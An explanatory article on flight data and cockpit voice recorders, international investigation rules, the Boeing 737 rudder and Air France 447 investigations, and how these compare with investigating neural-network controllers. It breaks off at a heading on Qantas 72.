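# Flight data recorders and air accident investigation as a model for investigating learned controllers

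## What flight recorders, accident investigators and learned controllers are

Flight recorders store measurements and sounds from an aircraft so that investigators can reconstruct a flight after an accident. Large airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores quantities such as airspeed and control positions, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores the sounds in the cockpit. After a crash, a government body recovers both recorders, examines their contents alongside the wreckage and other evidence, and publishes a report that usually recommends changes. International rules govern both the recorders and the investigation.

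Nobody wrote those rules with neural networks in mind, but engineers now build control systems out of such networks. When one of these systems contributes to a crash, somebody will have to find out why. Aviation is an obvious place to look for a method. How much of that method carries over depends on what a flight recorder stores and on what a network contains that could take the place of that data.

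### The recorders

A flight data recorder must keep data from at least the last 25 hours of operation, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2020). Sensors and onboard computers send readings to a collecting unit, which passes them to the recorder, most of them a few times a second. The rules specify which quantities, called *parameters*, must be recorded, and set the range, accuracy and sampling rate for each. The Canadian board gives the minimum as 88 parameters, a number that was far lower at first and rose after accidents. Many aircraft record far more, such as a new Boeing 737-800, with over 1,500, and an Airbus A380, with more than 2,800.

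The cockpit voice recorder has four channels. Three record the microphones of the pilot, the co-pilot and any other crew member, and the fourth records an area microphone, usually in the overhead panel between the pilots. The area microphone picks up speech and other sounds, including engine noise, stall warnings and the landing gear moving. Investigators can use these sounds to estimate engine speed and determine when events happened, according to *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

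That rule raised the recording time on newly built aircraft from two hours to 25, with later deadlines for smaller types. The first American units, in 1966, kept 30 minutes. Recording time matters because new sound replaces the oldest once the memory is full. A crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the last stretch, but after a near miss the aircraft flies on and the recorder keeps running. In July 2017 an Air Canada A320 cleared to land at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and passed over two aircraft before it began to climb. By the time airline officials learned how serious the event had been, the recorder had overwritten the audio. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018 and later reported at least 14 more.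 The FAA estimates that a 25-hour unit adds at most about $5,200 to the price.

Both recorders must meet the crash standard ED-112A, which the European equipment body EUROCAE published in September 2013. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada summarises the standard's survival tests as follows.

| Hazard | What the recorder must withstand |
|---|---|
| Impact | 3,400 g |
| Static crush | 5,000 pounds (about 2.3 tonnes) |
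| High-temperature fire | 1,100 °C for 1 hour |
| Low-temperature fire | 260 °C for 10 hours |
| Deep sea | Pressure at 20,000 feet (about 6,100 metres) for 30 days |

The impact figure is a deceleration of 3,400 times the acceleration of gravity, roughly what a recorder undergoes when it hits the ground at 360 km/h and stops within 15 centimetres. Each unit also has a locator beacon that switches on in water and transmits for 90 days. If the recorder comes back damaged, technicians move its memory unit to an intact recorder of the same model. In the worst case, they take the memory chips off the board and read them one at a time. They then need software and information from the manufacturer to put the data back in order.

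Many airlines also fit a quick access recorder, which takes the same feed as the flight data recorder but has no crash protection. Staff can collect its data by memory card, USB or mobile network. It can store over 2,000 parameters, at higher sampling rates than the protected recorder and sometimes over longer periods. Airlines use it to look for problems in ordinary flights, and national authorities usually do not require it. British European Airways introduced the device on its Trident jets in the 1960s, using recordings from normal service to prove for certification that their automatic landing system was safe.

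The protected recorders, by contrast, are "forensic by nature", as the chairs of a US advisory committee put it in the FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025). *Flight Recorders*, from Singapore's civil aviation authority (CAAS), also includes two less familiar protected types, one for cockpit images and one for data link messages. The American committee opposed requiring image recorders in airline operations, though it recommended them for commercial helicopters. Its reasons for caution included privacy and British research, which had found that investigators easily misread images in isolation and that the mistake can go unnoticed because images are so compelling.

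### Warren's proposal and the first mandates

Test aircraft had recorders before airliners did. In 1939 the French engineers François Hussenot and Paul Beaudouin built one that used a thin beam of light to record readings on photographic film. The film could not be reused, which was acceptable for test flights but made the recorder impractical for daily service.

The airliner flight recorder goes back to David Warren, a fuel chemist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne. In 1953 he was working on the crash of a de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner and a type that suffered several unexplained losses in those years. Warren had seen a miniature voice recorder at a trade show, and he reasoned that if a passenger had been using one and searchers had recovered it, they might have learned the cause from it. He set out the idea in a 1954 report and had a prototype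 by 1956. The prototype recorded on a magnetic medium that it could erase and reuse indefinitely, so it could stay on board flight after flight.

Aviation authorities showed little interest in the recorder until 1958, when Robert Hardingham, secretary of the British Air Registration Board, visited the laboratory and arranged a demonstration in Britain. Britain required data recorders from 1965 on new turbine-engined transports above 12,000 pounds, and soon afterwards on large piston-engined transports and all jet transports. American airliners received cockpit voice recorders from 1966.

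The press calls flight recorders "black boxes", although their casings are bright orange so that searchers can spot them. In engineering, a black box is a system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs, which is what people mean when they call a neural network a black box.

### Annex 6 and Annex 13

The international rules are based on the Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, keeps the detailed rules in numbered annexes to the convention.

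Annex 6 contains the rules on what an aircraft must record, including the international table of parameters. The FAA committee notes that ICAO based this table on ED-112A, the document that contains the crash tests. Part I of the annex, ICAO's *Operation of Aircraft* (2022), covers commercial aeroplanes and includes flight recorders in the same chapter as other equipment, such as weather radar and cabin crew seats.

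Annex 13, which covers what happens after an accident, was first adopted by ICAO's Council on 11 April 1951. The thirteenth edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), is now in force. It defines a flight recorder in one line and refers to Annex 6 for the specifications. Its provisions on recorders concern their use in an investigation. A note reserves their recovery and handling for qualified personnel, and an attachment gives guidelines for reading out and analysing the recordings. Most of the rest is procedure. The state where the accident happened normally investigates, through an *accident investigation authority* that must be independent of the aviation regulator. Other concerned states, such as the state of design, may each appoint an *accredited representative* to take part. The only aim of an investigation is prevention, not apportioning blame.

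The annex also defines accidents and serious incidents. An accident involves a death or serious injury, damage that would normally need major repair, or an aircraft that is missing or completely inaccessible. A serious incident is an event with a high probability of an accident. According to a note in the annex, the two differ "only in the result". The annex will also cover certain remotely piloted aircraft from 26 November 2026.

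The annexes contain two kinds of rules. A *standard*, written with "shall", is a specification whose uniform application ICAO recognises as necessary for the safety or regularity of air navigation, and states undertake to conform to it. A *recommended practice*, written with "should", is one that ICAO recognises only as desirable, and states undertake to try to conform to it. States put both into effect through their own laws and regulations.

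Under Article 38 of the Convention, a state may depart from a standard but must notify ICAO. This declared departure is called a *notified difference*. ICAO only invites states to give notice of departures from recommended practices. Opting out has limits because Article 26 of the Convention itself obliges a state to hold an inquiry into certain accidents on its territory, admit observers from the state where the aircraft is registered, and send that state the findings.

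Practice can lag far behind a standard, as it has with voice recorders. In 2016 ICAO adopted a 25-hour recording time for commercial aircraft above 27,000 kg built after 1 January 2021, and the European Union applied the same date. American rules required only two hours until Congress imposed the longer time on new airliners from May 2025. Changes to Annex 13 also take effect slowly. ICAO adopted the latest amendment on 27 March 2026, mainly to deal with conflicts of interest in investigations, but it will apply only from 23 November 2028, to give states time to change their laws. The Council of the European Union (2026) resolved to support the amendment and notify compliance, and also provided for the possibility that EU law will later differ from it.

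### A learned controller in miniature

A *learned controller* is a control or perception system whose behaviour comes from a trained neural network. A conventional autopilot, by contrast, follows rules that engineers wrote. The networks in real use are large, but a toy network has all the parts that matter here.

Suppose that a network has to hold an aeroplane at a chosen height. At each step it receives two inputs: *e*, the distance below the target height in hundreds of feet, and *v*, the rate of climb in thousands of feet per minute. It also has a number *m* left over from the step before. From these it computes two intermediate numbers and then an output *u*, the command to raise the nose, in degrees:

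- a₁ = max(0, 0.5*e* − *v* + 0.5*m*)
- a₂ = max(0, *v* − 0.5*e*)
- *u* = 2a₁ − 2a₂

The expression max(0, …) turns any negative result into zero. The fixed multipliers, such as 0.5 and 2, are the *weights*. A person chose them for this example, but in a real network they are set by training. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the output. The weights normally stay the same after training ends. The numbers a₁ and a₂ are *activations*, which the network computes afresh for each input. The network keeps a₁ as its memory and uses it as *m* in the next step.

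Now let the aeroplane sit 200 feet too low, without climbing, for two steps in a row.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input *e* | 2 | 2 |
| Input *v* | 0 | 0 |
| Memory *m* | 0 | 1 |
| Activation a₁ | 1 | 1.5 |
| Activation a₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Output *u* | 2° | 3° |

The sensor readings are the same at both steps, but the commands differ. An investigator who had the second step's inputs and a full list of the weights could not account for the third degree without also knowing the memory. The memory is an example of *state*, the information at a given moment that, together with later inputs, determines what a system does next. The state here is a single number, but in a large network it can contain millions.

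Besides being large, a learned controller is hard to interpret because its activations come without names, units or permitted ranges. In the toy network, a₁ measures how much the aeroplane needs to climb because its author wrote the formula that way. Training produces weights that perform well on the examples, but it doesn't assign meanings to the activations.

Each parameter on a flight data recorder has a defined meaning before the aircraft first flies. Once the file is decoded, investigators in Ottawa and Singapore can read airspeed in knots the same way, without asking the manufacturer what the number means. A recorder can therefore work with at most a few thousand labelled physical quantities, and the law requires far fewer. What would a recorder have to store to serve the same purpose for a neural network?

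## The list of recorded parameters and how accidents lengthened it

Aviation's list of quantities to record began with about five and now has more than 80. The Boeing 737 is the clearest case of accidents lengthening the list. In the 1990s, three 737s suddenly yawed or rolled out of control. Two of them crashed, and neither one's recorder had stored the position of the rudder.

### What one entry specifies

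An entry for a mandatory parameter names a quantity and sets four limits on how the aircraft records it. The *range* is the span of values the recorder must be able to store. The *sampling interval* is the longest permitted time between two readings. *Accuracy* is how far the value read out afterwards may differ from the sensor's input, and *resolution* is the smallest step between two stored values. Here are three entries from Singapore's version of the ICAO table, in CAAS's *Aviation Specifications 2 Flight Recorders* (2018).

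| Quantity | Range | Longest interval | Accuracy | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure altitude (height worked out from air pressure) | −1,000 ft to the aircraft's maximum certified altitude plus 5,000 ft | 1 s | ±100 ft to ±700 ft | 5 ft |
| Roll attitude (how far the wings tilt) | ±180° | 0.25 s | ±2° | 0.5° |
| Primary controls for pitch, roll and yaw: pilot's input and/or position of the surface | Full range | 0.25 s, or 0.125 s on newer types | ±2°, unless the aircraft needs better | 0.2% of full range, or as installed |

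Accuracy and resolution are easy to confuse. A recorder that meets the altitude entry may be wrong by 100 feet and still show a 10-foot climb correctly, as long as the error stays constant during the climb. Investigators often care more about such changes than about the absolute value. The interval between readings also matters, because the recorder misses any movement of a control surface that begins and ends between two readings.

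The table has 82 entries, of which 19 apply to every aeroplane. The other 63 are marked with an asterisk and apply only if the aircraft's systems or crew already use a source of that information, so an aeroplane without an ice detector does not need one just for the recorder. One entry can also cover several signals. The controls entry covers three axes, and another covers nine quantities for each engine, so the 82 entries on this list cannot be compared directly with the 88 on the American one.

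Operators must keep the equations that turn stored numbers back into feet or degrees. They inspect the recordings every year, or every two years if the system has proved reliable, and they recalibrate sensors that serve only the recorder at least every five years. If one mandatory parameter is recorded incorrectly, the whole recorder system counts as unserviceable.

### From foil to digital recorders

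Early airliner recorders scratched lines into a slowly moving strip of metal foil. Each quantity needed its own stylus and its own part of the strip, so the recorders captured only altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration over time. A digital recorder stores numbers one after another, so adding a quantity requires just a sensor and a place in the sequence.

In 1987 the FAA's *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders* rule required digital recorders with more parameters. How many more depended on the aircraft's age, as the NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427* (1999) sets out:

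- 11 parameters, by May 1995, for large aeroplanes of a type certified before October 1969;
- 17 for types certified after that date, and for any aeroplane built after May 1989;
- 31 for any aeroplane built after October 1991.

The first of these dates applies to the aircraft type, not the individual aircraft. A regulator certifies a design once, and the manufacturer can then develop new variants of it for decades. The 737 was a 1960s design, so a 737-300 built in the 1980s had to record only 11 parameters. Airlines originally had until May 1994 to install the recorders. That month, the FAA's *Extension of Compliance Date for Installation of Digital Flight Data Recorders* (1994) gave airlines up to another year for older, noisier aircraft that they would soon have to modify or retire anyway.

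### Three Boeing 737s

On 3 March 1991 United Airlines flight 585, a 737-200, was lining up to land at Colorado Springs in gusty wind when it yawed and rolled to the right, pitched nose down and hit the ground. All 25 people aboard died. The voice recording ends about ten seconds after the upset began.

On 8 September 1994, USAir flight 427, a 737-300, was approaching Pittsburgh when it flew into another aircraft's wake and began to roll left. The FAA's *Boeing Model 737-3B7* describes how the bank passed 40 degrees while the aircraft slowed to 186 knots and left its assigned altitude of 6,000 feet. The plane crashed 28 seconds after meeting the wake, killing all 132 people aboard.

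The recorders from both crashes yielded usable data. The NTSB gives the following readings per second.

| Quantity | United 585 | USAir 427 |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude, airspeed, heading, microphone keying | 1 each | 1 each |
| Vertical acceleration | 8 | 8 |
| Pitch attitude, longitudinal acceleration | none | 4 each |
| Roll attitude, control column position | none | 2 each |
| Exhaust temperature, fuel flow, compressor speed, fan speed | none | 1 each per engine |
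| Rudder position, rudder pedal position | none | none |

United 585's recorder stored five parameters, and USAir 427's stored 13. The literature often calls the USAir recorder an "11-parameter" unit because the law did not yet require its exhaust temperature and fuel flow readings. United 585's recorder was digital but stored little more than a foil strip would have. For the ten seconds that mattered, investigators had about ten values each for heading and altitude, and no direct record of the roll.

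The rudder is the hinged surface at the back of the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. On the 737 a hydraulic unit moves it, and a valve in that unit, with two slides, one inside the other, directs the fluid. Investigators had early reason to suspect this system. In the week before the Colorado Springs crash, pilots had twice reported that the aircraft's rudder moved by itself. In July 1992 a ground check at United led to the discovery that a jam between the two slides could, in some valves, drive the rudder the opposite way from the pilot's command. But investigators found that the dimensions of the valve from flight 585 ruled out that particular reversal.

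The rival explanation was a *rotor*, a rolling mass of air that forms downwind of mountains. The five parameters recorded on United 585 gave some evidence against a rotor but could not rule one out. Recorders on other aircraft that had flown through horizontal vortices had shown a brief jump in altitude and odd airspeed readings, and United 585's recorder showed neither. In December 1992, after 21 months, the NTSB reported that it had found no conclusive evidence for any cause.

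USAir 427 led the NTSB to reopen the question, and a third 737 provided more evidence in June 1996. Eastwind Airlines flight 517 yawed and rolled near Richmond, Virginia, at about 4,000 feet and 250 knots, but its pilots regained control and landed, so the NTSB (1996) could examine undamaged rudder parts and compare the event with flight tests and a simulation. The aircraft's speed may have saved it, because below a speed called the crossover airspeed, even full use of the roll controls cannot counter the roll caused by a rudder at its limit. United 585 had been flying at only 160 knots.

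### Working out the rudder from the motion

A rudder turns the aircraft, and both crash recorders had stored the heading. In principle, then, an investigator can calculate one from the other. With the wings nearly level, the turning motion of an aeroplane roughly obeys this equation:

*I* · *a* = *R* · δ + *S* · β − *D* · *r* + *W*

On the left, *a* is the yaw acceleration (how quickly the turning speeds up) and *I* is the aircraft's moment of inertia, its resistance to such a change. On the right, δ is the rudder angle, β is the sideslip (the angle between the nose and the oncoming air), and *r* is the rate of turn. *R*, *S* and *D* describe how strongly each of these acts at a given airspeed, and the manufacturer knows them from wind tunnels and test flights. *W* is the push from disturbed air, such as another aircraft's wake. Solving for the rudder gives:

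δ = (*I* · *a* − *S* · β + *D* · *r* − *W*) / *R*

If recorded headings are put straight into this formula, the rounding error can be as large as the acceleration being measured. Suppose the recorder stores the heading once a second, to the nearest half degree, so that each value may be off by up to a quarter of a degree. The acceleration is the first heading plus the third, minus twice the second, so the rounding errors can add up to 1 degree per second squared. USAir 427 reached a turn rate of about 5 degrees per second, and a turn that builds up to that rate over five seconds has an average acceleration of about 1 degree per second squared.

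Simulation avoids this problem by running the calculation forwards. Investigators propose a sequence of rudder and control wheel movements, compute how the aircraft would have flown, and compare the result with the recorded headings, altitudes, speeds and accelerations. They adjust the proposed movements until the computed flight matches the recorded one. For the 737 cases, Boeing supplied models of the controls, engines and aerodynamics to calculate the forces on the aircraft at each moment. The NTSB wrote its own equations to calculate the aircraft's motion from those forces, and Boeing ran similar simulations separately.

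Computation cannot remove *W*, though. A strong push from the air and a large rudder movement can produce the same change of heading, and USAir 427 had just hit a wake while United 585 was flying through gusts. Any estimate of the rudder movement therefore depends on an estimate of the air movement. According to the Los Angeles Times (1999), the NTSB's staff had to make assumptions because none of the three aircraft had a modern recorder. The staff could test some of these assumptions against other evidence. They found that the rotor would have had to be 36 times stronger than any on record in the Colorado Springs area to explain the United 585 crash there.

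AVweb's *USAir 427*, a collection of the parties' submissions, includes US Airways' claim that everyone seemed to agree the aircraft's rudder had gone fully left. The parties still disagreed about who or what had moved it. A pilot pressing the left pedal would have produced that movement, but so would a faulty valve while a pilot pressed the right pedal. The aircraft flies the same way in both cases, so no simulation of its flight can distinguish them.

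Investigators could not settle this from the wreckage either. A bent rod in the rudder's hydraulic unit suggested that the rudder was about 2 degrees to the right at impact, but this was only its position at the end of a 28-second sequence. So specialists studied the pilots' speech and breathing on the voice recordings for signs of effort, and engineers tested how valves behaved when they jammed. The tests revealed a second way for the rudder to reverse, in which the outer slide sticks to the valve housing away from its neutral position and the inner slide then travels too far.

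In March 1999, four and a half years after the USAir crash, the NTSB concluded that the most likely cause was a rudder reversal produced by a jam. It also judged the voice recording, the simulation and the human performance evidence from United 585 to be consistent with a reversal, most likely from the same kind of jam. Ten years after the United crash, the NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, United Airlines Flight 585* (2001) replaced the 1992 finding that the cause was undetermined.

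Boeing was not persuaded, having found no physical evidence of such a jam in any of the three aircraft. It suggested a different cause for each: pilot error at Pittsburgh, wind at Colorado Springs, and a badly adjusted yaw damper (a device that makes small automatic rudder corrections) on the Eastwind aircraft. A single mechanism that accounts for all three events is more convincing, particularly since tests had shown that it could work, but it is still an inference, and the NTSB worded it as one. Most of the argument would have been unnecessary if the flight data recorders had stored a few more values per second.

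### Two assumptions behind a short list

A short list makes sense only if engineers know in advance which quantities will matter. That is a reasonable assumption for an aeroplane, which moves in three directions and rotates about three axes, driven by a modest number of surfaces and engines. Yet the minimum list in force in 1994 did not include the position of any control surface, although engineers knew all of these surfaces and could measure their positions easily enough. Once the gap was obvious, the missing parameters were easy to add, because "rudder position" already had a meaning and a unit. Singapore's separate list for lightweight recorders leaves room for quantities that nobody foresaw. Its 29th and last entry is "Novel/unique aircraft features", with the range and interval given only as "as required".

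The second assumption, that investigators can use the laws of flight to calculate whatever the list leaves out, was partly true in the 737 cases. Investigators used the equations of motion to derive a credible rudder movement from heading, speed and acceleration. They could not work out the pilot's pedal input from that movement, because the pedals were connected to the rudder through a valve that might have failed, and a command can't be recovered from the output of a broken part. Calculation is less useful for filling gaps when the machine didn't behave as designed, which is usually when investigators need it most.

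### The 1997 rule and its 88 parameters

In February 1995, six months after the USAir crash and before reaching its own conclusions, the NTSB asked the FAA to require every 737 in airline service to record additional parameters by the end of that year: lateral acceleration, the pilots' inputs in pitch, roll and yaw, and the positions of the matching control surfaces. Sideslip and rudder both push an aircraft sideways, so lateral acceleration gives investigators a second equation to use with the one for turning. The NTSB also asked for longer parameter lists on other types of airliner and on new aircraft.

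The FAA agreed about the parameters but not the date. It replied that airlines could not modify their 737s that quickly without grounding many of them, and might have to modify them again once the wider rules came out. An industry working group met for months without producing a formal recommendation. The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) appeared on 17 July 1997, nearly three years after the USAir crash. It lists 88 parameters, and the number that an aircraft must record depends on its age. All 88 apply to aeroplanes built after 19 August 2002, as the FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations* notice confirms. The FAA also raised the required recording time from eight hours to 25, which was already the industry standard.

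Several companies argued during the consultation that some parameters could be calculated instead of measured. Flight Systems Engineering thought that analysts could work out lateral acceleration from other data, which would save up to $3,000 per aircraft for a new sensor. Embraer, the Brazilian manufacturer, wanted aircraft with mechanical controls to record either the pilot's input or the surface position, because one could be derived from the other. The FAA rejected both proposals, citing the NTSB's experience that derived information may involve too many variables to support a finding of probable cause. That fitted the two 737 investigations, since one had not established a cause by then and the other was still under way. The ICAO table still allows something close to Embraer's proposal for aircraft on which a moving surface also moves the pilot's control.

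The last item on the 1997 list, number 88, is the force that the pilots apply to the wheel, the column and the pedals. Embraer considered it unnecessary. On USAir 427 it would have been the most valuable measurement on the recorder, because investigators could have used it to tell whether the rudder went left because a pilot pressed the left pedal or reversed while a pilot pressed the right one. Singapore's table requires the pedal sensor to cover 165 pounds in each direction.

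Avro, another manufacturer, objected that the FAA had drawn up the list around one type of aircraft with few accidents. The objection has some merit. The FAA acknowledged that the list could give that impression, but answered that the parameters concern functions every aeroplane has. It more readily accepted a consultant's request to record accelerations in steps of 0.004 g instead of 0.01 g, because investigators need to detect an aircraft bouncing over the joints in a runway.

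A longer list also needs a faster recorder. Recorders store their data in *words* of 12 bits, and each word can take 4,096 different values. That is plenty for roll, where 360 degrees in half-degree steps makes 720 values. Altitude needs more. For an airliner certified to 41,000 feet, the required range spans 47,000 feet, or 9,400 steps of 5 feet, which takes two words. Embraer told the FAA that existing units stored 64 to 128 words per second and that 88 parameters would need 256. At 1,024 words per second, a rate that recorders have since reached, the arithmetic is as follows:

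- 1,024 words × 12 bits = 12,288 bits, or 1,536 bytes per second
- 1,536 bytes × 90,000 seconds (25 hours) = 138,240,000 bytes, or about 138 megabytes

So more than a full day of flying comes to about 92 million numbers, which a large neural network can exceed within seconds.

### Later additions, and the resistance to retrofits

The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Requirements* (2002) relaxed some 1997 requirements that certain aircraft could not meet without an "unintended and expensive retrofit". The FAA's *Digital Flight Data Recorder Requirements* (2003) exempted more aircraft types because of the cost.

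The list kept growing for the 737. In 1999 the NTSB asked for more rudder data on most 737s by July 2000, including the yaw damper's commands and whether the standby rudder system was on. Boeing had redesigned the valve by then, but the NTSB argued that the rudder system might still fail in other ways. The FAA did not act until December 2008, and its *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes* (2008) covered only 737s built after 18 August 2000. The American list now ends at item 91, the status of the standby rudder valve.

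The next additions may come from the FAA advisory committee that reported in August 2025. For new types of aeroplane, it recommends adopting the current ICAO table, which would add four items to the American list:

- cabin pressure altitude, which shows how well the cabin is holding its pressure;
- the aircraft's weight as its computers calculate it;
- the flight director command, meaning the pitch and roll that the cockpit display tells the pilots to fly;
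- vertical speed.

A fifth quantity, the position of each engine's fuel metering valve, would be added to an existing entry. The ICAO table also requires 16 readings per second for acceleration and eight for the primary controls on recent aircraft types. The newer industry standard, ED-112B, has a longer list, but the committee advised against it because neither ICAO nor any country had adopted it.

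Congress required in 2024 that airliners on long overwater routes have some way to deliver their mandatory parameters without anyone retrieving the recorder from the seabed. The committee took the same approach to this requirement, and wants it to apply only to new aircraft types and no earlier than the end of 2036.

The committee opposes any additions to the list for aircraft already in service, because the data come mostly from other systems, such as the engines and the cockpit displays. To record a new quantity, engineers may have to rewire the aircraft or alter the software of a safety-critical system, and then certify the change. The committee estimates that changing one critical system costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, compared with up to $60,000 for a recorder. Higher sampling rates can also require changes to these systems. If a system sends out a value once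 a second and the recorder samples it twice a second, the second reading is just a copy of the first.

Countries differ on which aircraft must record the new ICAO parameters. China and Singapore require them only on new aircraft types. The European Union and Britain also require them on newly built aircraft of older types, except for any parameter that would mean changing more than the recording system. India requires them on all newly built aircraft, possibly by accident. According to the committee, ICAO had mistakenly written "shall" instead of "should" in a recommendation, and India copied the text almost word for word.

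The cost argument is serious, though the committee consisted largely of the airlines, manufacturers and unions that such rules affect. Waiting for new types would also be slow. By the committee's own figures, the most common airliners have designs up to 50 years old, and a single aircraft can fly for 20 years or more. USAir 427, a 737, recorded few parameters in 1994 because the legal requirement depended on the age of the aircraft's design. Under the committee's proposal, a 737 built in the 2030s would still be exempt from the new entries for the same reason.

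## What recovered recorder data settled and what it left open

The recorders of the two 737s that crashed in 1991 and 1994 stored five and 13 parameters, and investigators argued for years about rudder movements that neither recorder had measured. The recorder of an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 stored about 1,300. Technicians had extracted all the data by the day after they started, and it showed clearly how the aircraft crashed. The investigators took almost 14 more months to finish their report, and they never established why one of the pilots kept pulling the nose up.

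A recording may help to answer three different questions about an accident:

- What did the aircraft do?
- What did its systems command?
- Why did the systems, or the crew, act as they did?

Sensors measure the aircraft's motion directly, so a modern recorder usually settles what the aircraft did. It also shows what the systems commanded, if its parameters include those commands and their inputs. The reason for this behavior is harder to establish because no sensor measures it. It may lie in a line of code, a design decision made 20 years earlier, or what a pilot believed at the time.

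Recorded data are most useful for ruling explanations out. Any explanation of a crash implies certain values on the recorder, and if the recorder holds different ones, the explanation is wrong. But two explanations that imply the same values both survive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, makes this exact. For two explanations A and B and recorded data D:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

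The left side is how many times more probable A is than B once the data are known. The last fraction compares how well the two explanations predict the data. If the data could not have occurred under A, the fraction is zero and A is ruled out. If both explanations predict the data equally well, the fraction is 1 and the data don't help investigators choose between them, however many parameters were recorded. That happened with USAir 427, where either a pilot pressing the left pedal or a reversed valve would have produced the same flight. Investigators need design records, tests or testimony to choose between such explanations.

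### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447 disappeared between Rio de Janeiro and Paris with 228 people on board. The crew had sent no emergency message, and no radar covered that part of the ocean. *Time to Reflect* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes how investigators spent 23 months unsure whether they would find the recorders or be able to read their data.

The investigators did have other evidence. The aircraft had automatically sent maintenance messages to the airline, and about three hours after the crash an Air France maintenance officer thought they pointed to the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The French and Brazilian navies also collected about 1,000 pieces of floating debris, and France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, worked out where most of them had been in the aircraft. Its *Final Report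 On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes galleys, toilet doors and luggage racks squashed vertically along the whole length of the cabin. Oxygen mask containers had still been closed on impact, so the cabin had not lost pressure. The aircraft had hit the water in one piece, with its nose up and falling fast.

The debris had excluded a break-up in the air. The remaining evidence suggested that the airspeed readings had failed and that the aircraft had then fallen into the sea intact, but it did not show what linked the two events. Failed readings alone were not enough to cause a crash. The BEA studied 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s and A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise, and the crews had survived. Severe turbulence, a fault in the flight control computers or the pilots' handling could each have explained why this flight crashed.

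The recorders' locator beacons transmitted for at least 30 days, compared with the 90 days now required. Ships towing underwater listening devices passed close to the wreck on 22 and 23 June 2009 but detected no signal. Two sonar searches, one covering 1,100 square kilometres and the other nearly 6,300, also failed to find the wreck. On 2 April 2011 an underwater vehicle found it at a depth of 3,900 metres, 12 km from the last position the aircraft had sent.

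The flight data recorder's memory board was undamaged. The voice recorder's boards had broken components. After technicians replaced these, the first download was a few dozen seconds short and had the crash in the wrong place. The pointers, which mark where a recording starts and ends in the memory, were inconsistent. The BEA read every chip separately and put the sound back in order.

The data showed in detail what happened in the flight's last four minutes and 23 seconds. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the airspeed readings disagreed, probably after ice crystals had blocked the probes. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and that display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The pilot flying, who sat on the right, pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed. It then *stalled*,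 meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. This *angle of attack* later exceeded 40 degrees, and the aircraft fell at more than 10,000 feet per minute until it hit the sea.

To check whether the computers had malfunctioned, the BEA recalculated the movements of the elevators and horizontal stabiliser from the pilots' recorded inputs. The results matched the recorded positions until the end of the flight. The computers had responded correctly to the pilots' inputs, which ruled out a computer fault as the cause of the climb.

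A second simulation, of the aircraft itself, covered only the first 54 seconds, because the aircraft then left the range of conditions covered by flight-test data. It showed that the turbulence had been light and that the pilot's inputs had caused most of the pitching. If he had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, with only small changes in pitch and height. No recorder could have stored this last result, because it is hypothetical, so the BEA derived it by combining the recorded data with a model of how the aircraft flies.

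The recorder stored 1,300 parameters, including the airspeeds shown on the left-hand display and a standby instrument, but not the airspeed on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot who was flying. If the left-hand speed became invalid, the recorder substituted the right-hand one without marking the change, so an analyst had to know the recorder's design to tell which display a number came from. The BEA partly reconstructed the missing speed from the maintenance messages and from memory chips in two other computers. The right-hand probe had begun to freeze at about 2:10:04 and had cleared by 2:10:46 at the latest. Two sequences of freezing and thawing fitted the data between those times, and the BEA could not tell which was right.

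The flight director shows its commands on the display as a pair of bars. The recorder stored whether the bars were visible but not their position. The BEA recalculated the position and found that the bars had shown a nose-up command for part of the climb. The American advisory committee of 2025 wants new aircraft types to record flight director commands, among other added quantities.

That left the pilot's reasons. The BEA could understand a first sharp pull on the controls by a startled pilot, but not why he kept doing it. It checked whether he had been sitting badly and pulling by accident, and found his recovered seat adjusted to suit his build. The recorded control check before take-off also showed that he could move the stick sideways without pulling it back. Several explanations remained:

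- He may have been concentrating on the roll, the speed or the warning messages.
- He had wanted to climb before the autopilot disconnected, and may have begun to do so more or less consciously.
- The clear sky above the cloud may have attracted him.
- He may have been too overloaded to handle the aircraft properly.
- Turbulence may have disguised how the aircraft was responding.

He never said what he was trying to do, and all of these explanations predict the same stick movements, so the recordings could not show which was correct.

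Design information explained some of the confusion in the cockpit. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped even though the stall was getting worse. The computers are designed to reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed falls below 60 knots, and without a valid reading there is no warning. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The recorder captured the times, but making sense of them required knowing the 60-knot rule.

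The BEA also used other pilots' testimony and the crew's training records. Nine of the 13 comparable flights had a stall warning, and in the earlier incidents the BEA studied, almost all the crews who heard one had found it surprising and irrelevant. The two copilots of flight 447 had never practised manual flying or the unreliable airspeed procedure at high altitude in an aircraft. This evidence makes their failure to recognise the stall much less strange than the recorder data alone would suggest, though it does not prove what either man thought.

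### Qantas 72

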